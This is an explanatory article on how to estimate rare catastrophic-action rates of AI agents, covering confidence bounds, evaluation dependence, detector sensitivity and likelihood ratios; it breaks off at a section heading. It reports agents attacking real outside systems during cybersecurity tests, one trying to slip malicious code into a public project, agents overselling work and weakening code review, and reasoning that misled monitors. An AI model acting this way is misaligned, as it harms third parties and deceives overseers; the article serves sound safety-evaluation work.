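# Estimating how often AI agents take rare catastrophic actions

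## What is being estimated, and why ordinary statistics falls short

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and calling other software, and chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. Developers typically test an agent on hundreds or thousands of tasks before release, and often it causes no disaster in any of them. Suppose an agent has run ten thousand times and has never wiped a production database or sent money to the wrong account. Someone must then estimate, from zero recorded disasters, how often it would do such a thing with a million users.

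AI agents produce their words and commands partly at random, so the same agent on the same task can act harmlessly nearly every time and catastrophically on rare occasions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that safe deployment therefore depends on how often such events occur, not on whether they can. Finding a prompt that makes an agent fail shows that it can fail, but doesn't measure how often it does.

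### Episodes, rates and bounds

An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the end. Its trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did at each step. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an episode a "trial" and its record a "transcript" or "trajectory". The guide also separates the record from the outcome. For example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The guide treats "the agent" as a model together with its scaffold, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its commands. A rate measured with one scaffold may not hold for the same model in another.

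A catastrophic action is one that meets a written definition of unacceptable harm, which testers fix before they start counting. In the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a research note from 2024, the rate of such actions appears as a probability:

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

Here x is a task, M(x) is what the system does with it, C is a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and D is the distribution from which the tasks are drawn. The rate depends on D and C as well as on the model. Kaur (2026) makes the same point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arguing that a harm rate also depends on how testers provoke the harm and how they score it. A stated rate therefore needs a target population, which is the mix of tasks and circumstances it is meant to cover.

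With no failures on record, the obvious estimate of the failure rate is zero, which nobody should believe. Statisticians instead report an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the data by a rule. If testers repeated the whole campaign many times, the rule would produce a number at or above the true rate in, say, 95% of the repetitions. This guarantee applies to the rule, not to any single number it produces. The distinction matters for agents because the guarantee covers only campaigns run the way the rule assumes.

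### The problem of scale

If an agent's true rate is one catastrophe per million episodes, the probability of seeing none in ten thousand independent tests is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. The same agent would cause an average of one catastrophe a day if it were used a million times a day.

| True rate | Chance that 10,000 independent tests show nothing | Average number of events per day at a million uses |
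|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

A test with no catastrophic actions nearly rules out the agent in the top row. It barely distinguishes between the agents in the bottom two rows, although one is ten times as dangerous as the other. The gap in scale between testing and use is also wider in practice than in this table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) compares evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions of queries a day.

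Running more tests improves the estimate only slowly. If an event occurs at a rate of p per episode, it turns up once every 1/p episodes on average, and a usefully precise estimate needs many events. The relative error of a plain count over n episodes is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% takes roughly a hundred observed events. At a rate of one in 100,000, that means ten million independent episodes. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, gives the same figure. Running that many episodes is expensive for short chatbot answers and may be impractical for agents, since ten million episodes of ten hours each add up to more than eleven thousand years of running time.

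There is good evidence that language models have low, nonzero failure probabilities of this kind. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and its errors probably account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having failed at least once, even if the model never answered harmfully. Even so, testing one answer per request clearly missed many failures.

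### The independent-trial model

The textbook method treats each episode as a toss of the same biased coin. Testers choose the number of trials, n, in advance. For each trial, they draw a task at random from the target population, start the agent fresh, and record whether a catastrophe occurs. The trials are then independent (no result affects another) and identically distributed (each has the same probability p of a catastrophe). The number of catastrophes follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound after zero catastrophes, which is close to 3/n.

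The conditional hazard is the probability that the next episode contains a catastrophic action, given everything that happened in earlier ones. Under the textbook model, the hazard is always p, so a tester can learn about future episodes from past ones. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) explain in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that if the probability could change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, past draws would carry no information about the next one, and no procedure could certify that testing had gone on long enough. A weaker condition than constancy can be enough. Li and colleagues study the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. In their basic setting, this chance can only fall as testing goes on, so a bound on its past values also bounds its future ones.

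### Where agent testing departs from the model

According to Kaur, any inference from test to deployment requires enough trials to tell signal from noise, test inputs that represent deployment, and good behavior that extends beyond the particular items in the test. In practice, all three requirements are hard to meet when testing agents, for different reasons.

**Episodes depend on one another.** Testers commonly run each task several times, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), each model attempted fifteen tasks five times under each of three conditions. Intervals that treated each task as one unit were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that counted every attempt as a separate trial.

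With rare events the distortion can be far larger. Suppose an agent always fails on one task in 500 and never on the others, so its average failure rate is 0.2%. Testers draw 100 tasks at random, run each 100 times, and see no failures. If those 10,000 episodes were independent, the probability of seeing no failures would be about two in a billion. But the episodes cover only 100 tasks, and there is an 82% chance that the agent fails on none of them.

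A shared environment can also make the outcomes of different episodes correlated. Anthropic warns in its guide that leftover files or exhausted memory can make separate runs fail for the same reason. In a 2026 assessment of security incidents, Anthropic described four runs of one evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, after a misconfiguration had left the test environment open to the internet. Because the runs shared that misconfiguration, it would be odd to treat them as independent evidence about a rate.

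Dependence between episodes reduces the amount of evidence they provide. If the tasks come from the target population, the observed failure rate is still right on average, but the upper bound comes out too low because n, the number of episodes, overstates how much the testers have learned. The right figure to use is the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would carry as much information as the dependent ones.

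**Testers look at results, then decide what to run next and when to stop.** Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1%. A batch of 300 episodes has no failures about 4.9% of the time, so a team that runs one batch and reports "below 1%" if it sees no failures will be wrong no more often than a 95% bound allows. Now suppose the team responds to each batch that has a failure with a small fix that does nothing, runs a new batch, and reports the first one without failures. Within ten batches, it has a 39% chance of wrongly reporting "below 1%". The calculation for the final batch is the same in both cases, but the second procedure no longer has the 95% guarantee.

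Choosing the tasks distorts the estimate in a different way. Red teams try to provoke failures, so they test where they expect to find them, and the share of failures in their records reflects their choices as much as the agent's behavior. In its note, the Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a process that generates inputs, which makes the failure rate well defined, with that process as D. But that D is not the target population. The resulting rate may be far too high for ordinary users and still too low for determined attackers, who, the Center observes, may put in more resources than the testers did. Testers can correct for the difference by weighting if they know exactly how their sampling differed from the target mix, but a red team that follows its hunches usually doesn't know this.

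**The agent may respond to being tested.** In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that can tell the difference might behave better in tests in order to pass them, or worse because it infers that nothing real is at stake.

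It is still unclear how much this changes behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers raised or lowered a model's awareness of being tested by adjusting its internal activations. Safety-relevant behavior shifted, but the size and direction varied between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do.

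If a given agent shows this effect, its test results are not a reliable guide to its behavior in deployment. Running more test episodes gives a more precise estimate of the rate under test conditions, but the rate in use may still be different. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this. Suppose an evaluation mixes test-like and realistic conditions in equal parts and reports only the average. A model that misbehaves every time in the test-like condition and never in the realistic one scores 50%, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The average can't distinguish the two models, however many episodes are run.

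A dangerous agent can also pass its tests without recognizing them as tests. The Alignment Research Center points out in its note that a system spends much more time in deployment than in training. A constant failure probability could therefore be too low to show up in training but high enough to make an eventual catastrophe likely. The textbook model holds perfectly in this case, and the only difficulty is how much longer deployment lasts than training.

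### Average rate, worst task, and the chance of at least one event

An agent's "risk" can mean several different numbers, and a claim about one is often mistaken for a claim about another. The elicitation probability, a term from Jones and colleagues, helps distinguish them. It is the probability, written p(x), that a model shows a given behavior in response to one fixed query x or, for an agent, on one fixed task x.

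The average rate, which is the p of the textbook model, is the mean of p(x) over the target population. A small group can account for most of it. *SCARCE* describes the users of a deployed model as a large benign majority and a small adversarial share. If one user in a thousand is adversarial and causes a failure once in a thousand tries, while everyone else encounters a failure once in a hundred million, the average rate is about one in a million and adversaries account for 99% of it. A test set of ordinary tasks would miss nearly all of that risk.

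The rate on the worst task is the largest p(x), and it matters when someone can find that task and repeat it. Estimates of it from a few examples are unreliable, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without hostile intent, can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The chance of at least one event in a deployment of N episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

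This holds when each episode has probability p of a catastrophe given that all earlier ones were harmless. Independent draws from the target population satisfy that condition even if some tasks are much riskier than others. For a known list of tasks with separate probabilities p₁, p₂, … and independent runs, the formula becomes one minus the product of the (1 − pᵢ) terms, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. They note that it can be high even when no single query is dangerous, because small probabilities compound.

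Two hypothetical agents show how much these numbers can differ. Agent A fails once in a million runs on every task. Agent B fails in one of every ten runs on one task in 100,000 and never fails on the other tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Rate on the worst task | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| At least one event in a million episodes, each on a freshly drawn task | 63% | 63% |
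| At least one event in a million episodes, all on one randomly drawn task | 63% | 0.001% |

The formula fails for agent B in the last row. A firm that has B repeat a single task a million times will almost certainly see no catastrophes, but if that task happens to be the bad one, it will see about 100,000. The expected number of catastrophes is one in every case. An attacker who knows the bad task has a 65% chance of causing a catastrophe with B in only ten attempts, but almost no chance with A.

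The expected number of events, Np, is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one event, 1 − (1 − p)^N, but the two are close only when Np is far below 1. Angell and colleagues make this mistake in passing when they use Np to approximate the chance for a million queries a day at a rate of one in a million, and get 1. The average is indeed one event a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%, because some days have two or more events and about 37% have none. The approximation never understates the chance, however strongly the episodes depend on one another.

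Either figure also needs to be reported with N, the number of uses it covers. The agent with a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe in one day of a million uses has a 99.9% chance of causing at least one within a week, if the hazard holds steady.

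## Defining the event and counting it

The figures so far are based on a known count of catastrophic actions. In practice, someone has to decide which actions qualify, what unit to count in and which runs to include in the denominator, and then find the events in the records. In 2026, two organizations discovered that AI agents had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. The organizations' counts differ enormously, largely because of such choices.

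### The 2026 incidents

Anthropic reviewed past cybersecurity tests of its Claude models in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In each incident, Claude gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems while working on a capture-the-flag exercise, where an agent must find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network.

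That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and logs of subagents (agents that do parts of a main agent's work). An automated filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

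The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw a far higher rate in its own test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions (those beyond the scope of the test) against real people or organizations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a count that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

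Nine in 43 is 21%. Anthropic's first three incidents took place in six runs, or 0.004% of the runs it reviewed, so the two rates differ by a factor of about 5,000. The settings differed too:

| | Anthropic's first review | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake, although the prompt ruled it out | Open on purpose |
| Runs | 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations | 122 runs of one challenge |
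| Known faults | Wrong network settings | In some runs, a faulty prompt that made the challenge seem unsolvable within its scope |
| What counted | Unauthorized access to outside systems | Out-of-scope actions against real targets, successful or not |
| Search of the records | Agentic search, which missed some transcripts | Automated scanning and expert analysis of all runs |

Both organizations had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and neither had explicitly forbidden the agents to act on the open internet. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain AISI's high rate, because some agents attacked outsiders even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely the behavior is in other contexts. The 21% also applies to conditions that AISI no longer uses. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating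 dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run.

### Which actions count

AISI has found no real-world harm from its incident. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. The count is therefore zero if the definition requires actual harm, and ten runs if it includes attempts. The count of harms depends on how carefully the maintainer checks code as well as on what the agent does. The count of attempts is therefore the better guide if the agent will work where nobody checks its code.

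A definition could also depend on what the agent believed, but this is hard to apply. In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September, the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. If the definition had included only attacks on targets the agent knew to be real, the count would have depended on which assessment was used. The count stayed at three because the definition was based on access.

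Precursors are harmful acts that stop short of a catastrophe, or that take place where no catastrophe is possible. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real target. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic classes misbehavior in its own simulations as early warning signs rather than real-world incidents. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, urge evaluators to treat undesired behavior as important evidence of alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Testers can accept both positions if they count precursors and catastrophes separately. Precursors are common enough to measure and may help in estimating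 how often catastrophes occur, but a rate that combined the two would not measure the frequency of either.

Fixing the definition in advance matters most for borderline cases. Anthropic reported that its wider search found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", a threshold based on the incidents already known. This threshold is sensible for investigating an incident but risky for a confidence bound, because a team that finds a borderline case can always decide that it falls just below the threshold.

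### The unit

AISI's events can be counted as one security incident, ten runs or nineteen separate actions. Many of the actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so the number of actions is a poor measure of how often such activity starts. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, because the four Opus 4.7 runs count as one incident.

The right unit depends on who will use the rate. Someone designing a monitor that approves or blocks each command needs a rate per step. A manager who hands tasks to an agent needs a rate per episode, and a company deciding on a release needs the chance of any event over the whole deployment. These figures can differ widely for the same agent. If each step has a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe, an episode of 1,000 steps has a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

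Rates per agent-hour can be compared across tasks of different lengths. At one event per 100,000 agent-hours, a one-minute episode carries a risk of one in six million and a 20-hour episode a risk of one in 5,000, so a per-episode rate measured on short tests would badly understate the danger of long episodes. Anthropic's seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Converting an hourly rate to a per-episode risk this way assumes that every hour is equally risky, which is doubtful here. In two of the first three incidents, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target, and an agent has more time to get stuck in a long run.

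A log file is not always the unit that testers want to count. Bosch (2026), in *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings*, audited 41,495 transcript files from one coding-agent system and found no validated way to determine session or task length from them. Of 87 files that spanned more than eight hours, 46 spanned less than eight hours without their longest gap. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts include subagent logs, so one episode may have left several transcripts, and the rate per transcript is lower than the rate per episode.

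### The denominator

The published counts allow several rates, all arithmetically correct:

| Events | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs | 43 AISI runs with Mythos 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 runs | 122 AISI runs with all models | 1 in 12 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review | 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 incidents | The same 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 7 runs | 9.2 million transcripts sent to the second stage | 1 in 1.3 million |
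| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| 4 incidents | The same 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four between its first review and its last, but the rate per record fell by a factor of about 2,600. The rate fell because the company had added hundreds of millions of records in which an attack on an outside system was much less likely or impossible, not because Claude had become safer. The filter found no sign of internet access in 98% of the added records.

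It helps to split the rate into two factors:

p = q × r,

where q is how often the agent meets a situation that invites the harmful act, and r is how often it then commits the act. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, engaged in such behaviors roughly 30% of the time. An agent that meets such a trap once in 20,000 runs and does harm in 80% of those cases has an overall rate of one in 25,000, which happens to be close to the figure from the first review. Correcting the network settings lowers q and leaves r where it was. A customer whose own systems contain similar traps should care mostly about r.

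None of these denominators describes ordinary use. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely there, because users rarely tell Claude to attack anything and the released models run with safeguards. That judgment is reasonable, but the incident counts can't be used to estimate how unlikely the behavior is. The counts may not even apply to other cybersecurity tests, because all four incidents happened in environments built by one outside partner.

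### False alarms

Agents produce far more records than people can read, so testers rely on automated detectors, often language models that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. Suppose catastrophic actions occur in one episode in 100,000 (p = 10⁻⁵). The detector flags all of them, but it also flags one harmless episode in 1,000 (f = 10⁻³). A million episodes then yield about 10 true cases and 1,000 false alarms, and 99% of the flags are wrong. In general, the genuine share of the flags is

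σp / (σp + f(1 − p)),

where σ is the detector sensitivity, the share of catastrophic actions that the search actually finds. To make even half the flags genuine, testers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold.

Testers have to check the flags one by one, because subtracting the expected number of false alarms leaves too much error. By chance alone, the total number of flags varies by about 32 from one batch of a million episodes to another, which is three times the number of true cases. Testers would also need a very exact value for f, since a 1% error in it shifts the estimate by ten events, which is the true number of events. In an example from Bosch, an anomaly detector flagged about 65% of the turns it scored, but nobody could turn that figure into a failure rate because there were no independent labels to compare against.

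Searching in stages, as Anthropic did, is the usual way to keep the checking manageable. Its filter sent only 1.9% of the transcripts to Claude. Even so, if Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of those, staff would have had to check 9,200 false alarms to find four incidents.

### Correcting for missed events

Checking flags removes false alarms but does nothing about events that the detector missed. A confirmed detection requires that a catastrophic action occur and that the detector find it, so confirmed detections occur at the rate d = σp. Testers can count these and compute an upper confidence bound u on d. If they also know that σ is at least s, then

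p = d/σ ≤ u/s.

With no detections in 100,000 independent episodes, the 95% upper bound u is about 3 in 100,000. If the detector is known to catch at least half of catastrophic actions, the upper bound on their true rate is about 6 in 100,000. Leaving false alarms in the count would only raise d, so the bound would be too high but still valid. Without the correction for missed events, the bound can be too low.

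In practice s is itself an estimate, and it can be wrong. If the rule for u fails in at most 2.5% of repetitions and the rule for s also fails in at most 2.5%, both hold in at least 95%, and u/s is a 95% bound. To estimate s, testers can plant m known events in the records. A detector with sensitivity s finds all m with probability s^m, if the detections are independent. Setting this to 2.5% gives s = 0.025^(1/m) for a detector that misses none of them. For 100,000 independent episodes with no detections, the results are:

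| Planted events, all found | Lower bound s | Upper bound u/s, per million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 93 |
| 10 | 69% | 53 |
| 30 | 88% | 42 |
| 100 | 96% | 38 |

Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again. This was easier than a fair test, because Anthropic knew about those incidents when it designed the search. Even in a fair test, finding all four would only support a sensitivity of at least 40%.

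### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

A search can fail before detection begins if it leaves out records, as Anthropic's first search left out a set of transcripts. When a search has several stages, their sensitivities multiply. If a filter passes 90% of true cases and a reviewer recognizes 90% of those, the search finds 81% of them. A filter for signs of internet access would miss an agent that destroyed a local database without going online, so finding nothing with that filter is no evidence about whether such disasters occurred.

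Detectors can also miss an incident because the agent gives a false justification for its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They caught two of its first three incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications from models could make monitoring harder. Catching two of three incidents gives a lower bound on sensitivity of only 9% at the 97.5% level used in the table. Correcting for sensitivity with that bound would multiply u by more than ten.

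Planted events give larger samples, but the result depends on the agent and on what the monitor can see. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points against GPT-5, but by much less against Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests this may be because the monitor saw only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, or because it already caught Sonnet very often without them. A sensitivity measured on one agent may therefore be wrong for another.

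Real incidents would make better test material, but few are available. METR released *MALT* (2025), a public set of 10,919 labeled agent transcripts, because the lack of such data limited attempts to measure monitors' accuracy. Reading a random sample of unflagged records can't replace such data when events are rare. If a person reads 1,000 of them and finds nothing, the rate of missed events is probably below 3 in 1,000, but that limit is 300 times the rate in the example above.

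The value of s must be correct for the mix of catastrophic actions that actually occurs. Suppose a detector finds 95% of blatant cases and 5% of those that the agent explains away. Testers who plant only blatant cases will measure 95%, but if the agent explains away half of the real cases, the true figure is 50%. Testers cannot plant a kind of event that nobody has imagined, so for such events the only safe value of s is zero, which gives no bound on the rate. They can respond by narrowing the definition to the kinds of event on which they have tried the detector, and stating that restriction alongside the rate.

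### Counting in real coding sessions

Records of real use at least provide a denominator of tasks that people actually gave to agents. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) uses records of about 8,600 sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and the research organization's own work. Transluce looked for overselling, which means leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a review process without the user's permission.

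Claude Opus 5, a language model, used a detailed rubric to judge whether each transcript showed the behavior, whether that judgment was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with signs of malicious intent) or have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production. Under the rubric, a misleading claim counted even if the agent later corrected it, and if severity was in doubt, the case was not counted as severe.

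To check the judge, Transluce ran it on 100 random sessions, read cases it had flagged as severe, and compared its results with a small set of hand-labeled transcripts. For each severe case, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the strongest argument for the agent's innocence and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
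|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The checks on severe cases mainly targeted false alarms. The second model reviewed only cases already flagged as severe, so it could remove cases from the count but not add any. That makes the severe cases more credible, but an upper bound would still require dividing by s. Transluce found lies of omission especially hard to detect, because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something missing. It also notes that without the full codebase, it is often unclear from a transcript how serious a skipped test is.

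The severe rate for monitor evasion also depends heavily on who was using the agents. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half the total, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules for code review. Many other sessions required no review, so the agent had nothing to evade. A rate per session with review rules would be higher than 1.9%, and it would be more relevant to a firm that imposes such rules on every project. Pooling the two datasets would give a severe rate of about 1.1%, which is too low for SWE-chat's users and too high for Transluce's.

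## How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers have decided what counts as a catastrophe, kept every record, and correctly found no catastrophes in them. If the episodes fit the independent-trial model, the testers can use a few lines of algebra to calculate an upper bound on the catastrophe rate.

### The bound after zero failures

An agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n independent episodes without a catastrophe, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

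(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, 4.6 takes the place of 3.

The same equation gives the number of clean episodes that a target requires:

| Target bound | Clean episodes, 95% confidence | Clean episodes, 99% confidence | Running time for 95%, at one hour per episode |
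|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 4,603 | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 | 460,515 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |

Testers can run episodes in parallel, so the years in the last column indicate expense more than waiting time. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more episodes, but each tenfold cut in the target rate takes ten times as many.

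A test of the minimum length is also hard to pass. An agent whose true rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of a clean record, and one whose rate is a tenth of the target fails the test about a quarter of the time. A team that wants good agents to pass can plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

### The bound after a few failures

With k failures in n episodes, the upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer has dropped to 5%:

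Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n episodes fail. This is the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. For rare events it is close to c/n, where c depends only on k:

| Failures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 3.00 | 4.74 | 6.30 | 7.75 | 11.84 |

Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, which gives a bound of 7.75/141,006, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 18,000). Counting the six affected runs instead raises the bound to 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. Both figures assume that the runs were independent and the search was complete. Neither assumption held, so the figures are more useful as examples of the formula than as bounds on Claude's behavior.

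### How far a clean record should change anyone's mind

Kaur asks how well a clean record separates two candidate rates, an unsafe rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r lies between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record at the unsafe rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test, so a Λ₀ near 1 means the test has barely changed the odds. With 520 prompts, an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still think the model 44% likely to be unsafe.

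Kaur derives the required ratio, τ, from the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds are O, release makes sense once Λ₀ is no larger than τ = 1/(L × O). A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching it takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Any budget puts a limit on this kind of evidence, which Kaur calls the evidential ceiling: the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds. If testers can afford at most N trials, a clean record can't reach the standard τ for any unsafe rate below

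p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and a mild standard of halving the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The regulator's stricter standard raises it to 9.2 × 10⁻⁵. A team that can run only 1,000 long agent episodes can't halve the odds for rates below 1.4 × 10⁻³. Comparing against a far safer model helps little, because even reducing r to zero only halves the boundary. Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule, one that counts borderline outputs as harmful, can lift a category above the boundary by raising p, but the test then measures the rate of a broader event, which may consist mostly of precursors.

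If one failure turns up, the likelihood ratio becomes

Λ₁ = (1/r)[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − 1).

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the two results compare as follows. Ratios below 1 favor the acceptable rate.

| Unsafe rate | Ratio after a clean record | Ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
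| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

One failure and a clean record are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), which is 1 in 750 here. For rarer harms, one failure is stronger evidence, because it roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean record barely changes them.

For more common harms, Kaur finds that a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 (on a logarithmic scale) at a rate of 1 in 100. At that rate, an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three times, so even a single failure suggests that the model is acceptable. One failure counts against the model only if the rate is below about 1 in 375. The rate must therefore be between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 for a clean record to outweigh a failure that counts against the model, and catastrophic actions should be far rarer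 than that.

### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight evaluation suites for language models. The only thing she took from each suite was its number of items, and she assumed the harm rates, so the audit is about size and not about the quality of the prompts. For five of the suites, the formulas above give:

| Suite | Items | 95% upper bound after a clean record | Chance of a clean record at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 |
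|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1 in 84 | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1 in 105 | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1 in 134 | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12% |

On seven of the eight suites, a model that fails once in 100 prompts has less than a 5% chance of a clean record. For a model that fails once in 100,000, even the largest suite would have to be more than 140 times its current size to bring that chance below 5%. Comparing two models is harder than bounding one model's failure rate. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, the suites detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

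The suites don't all measure harm, as Kaur acknowledges. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so a clean record on either would provide little evidence about harmful actions. The prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench also resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries, so a bound from such prompts doesn't apply to ordinary use without further argument.

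### Why attack success is the wrong measure

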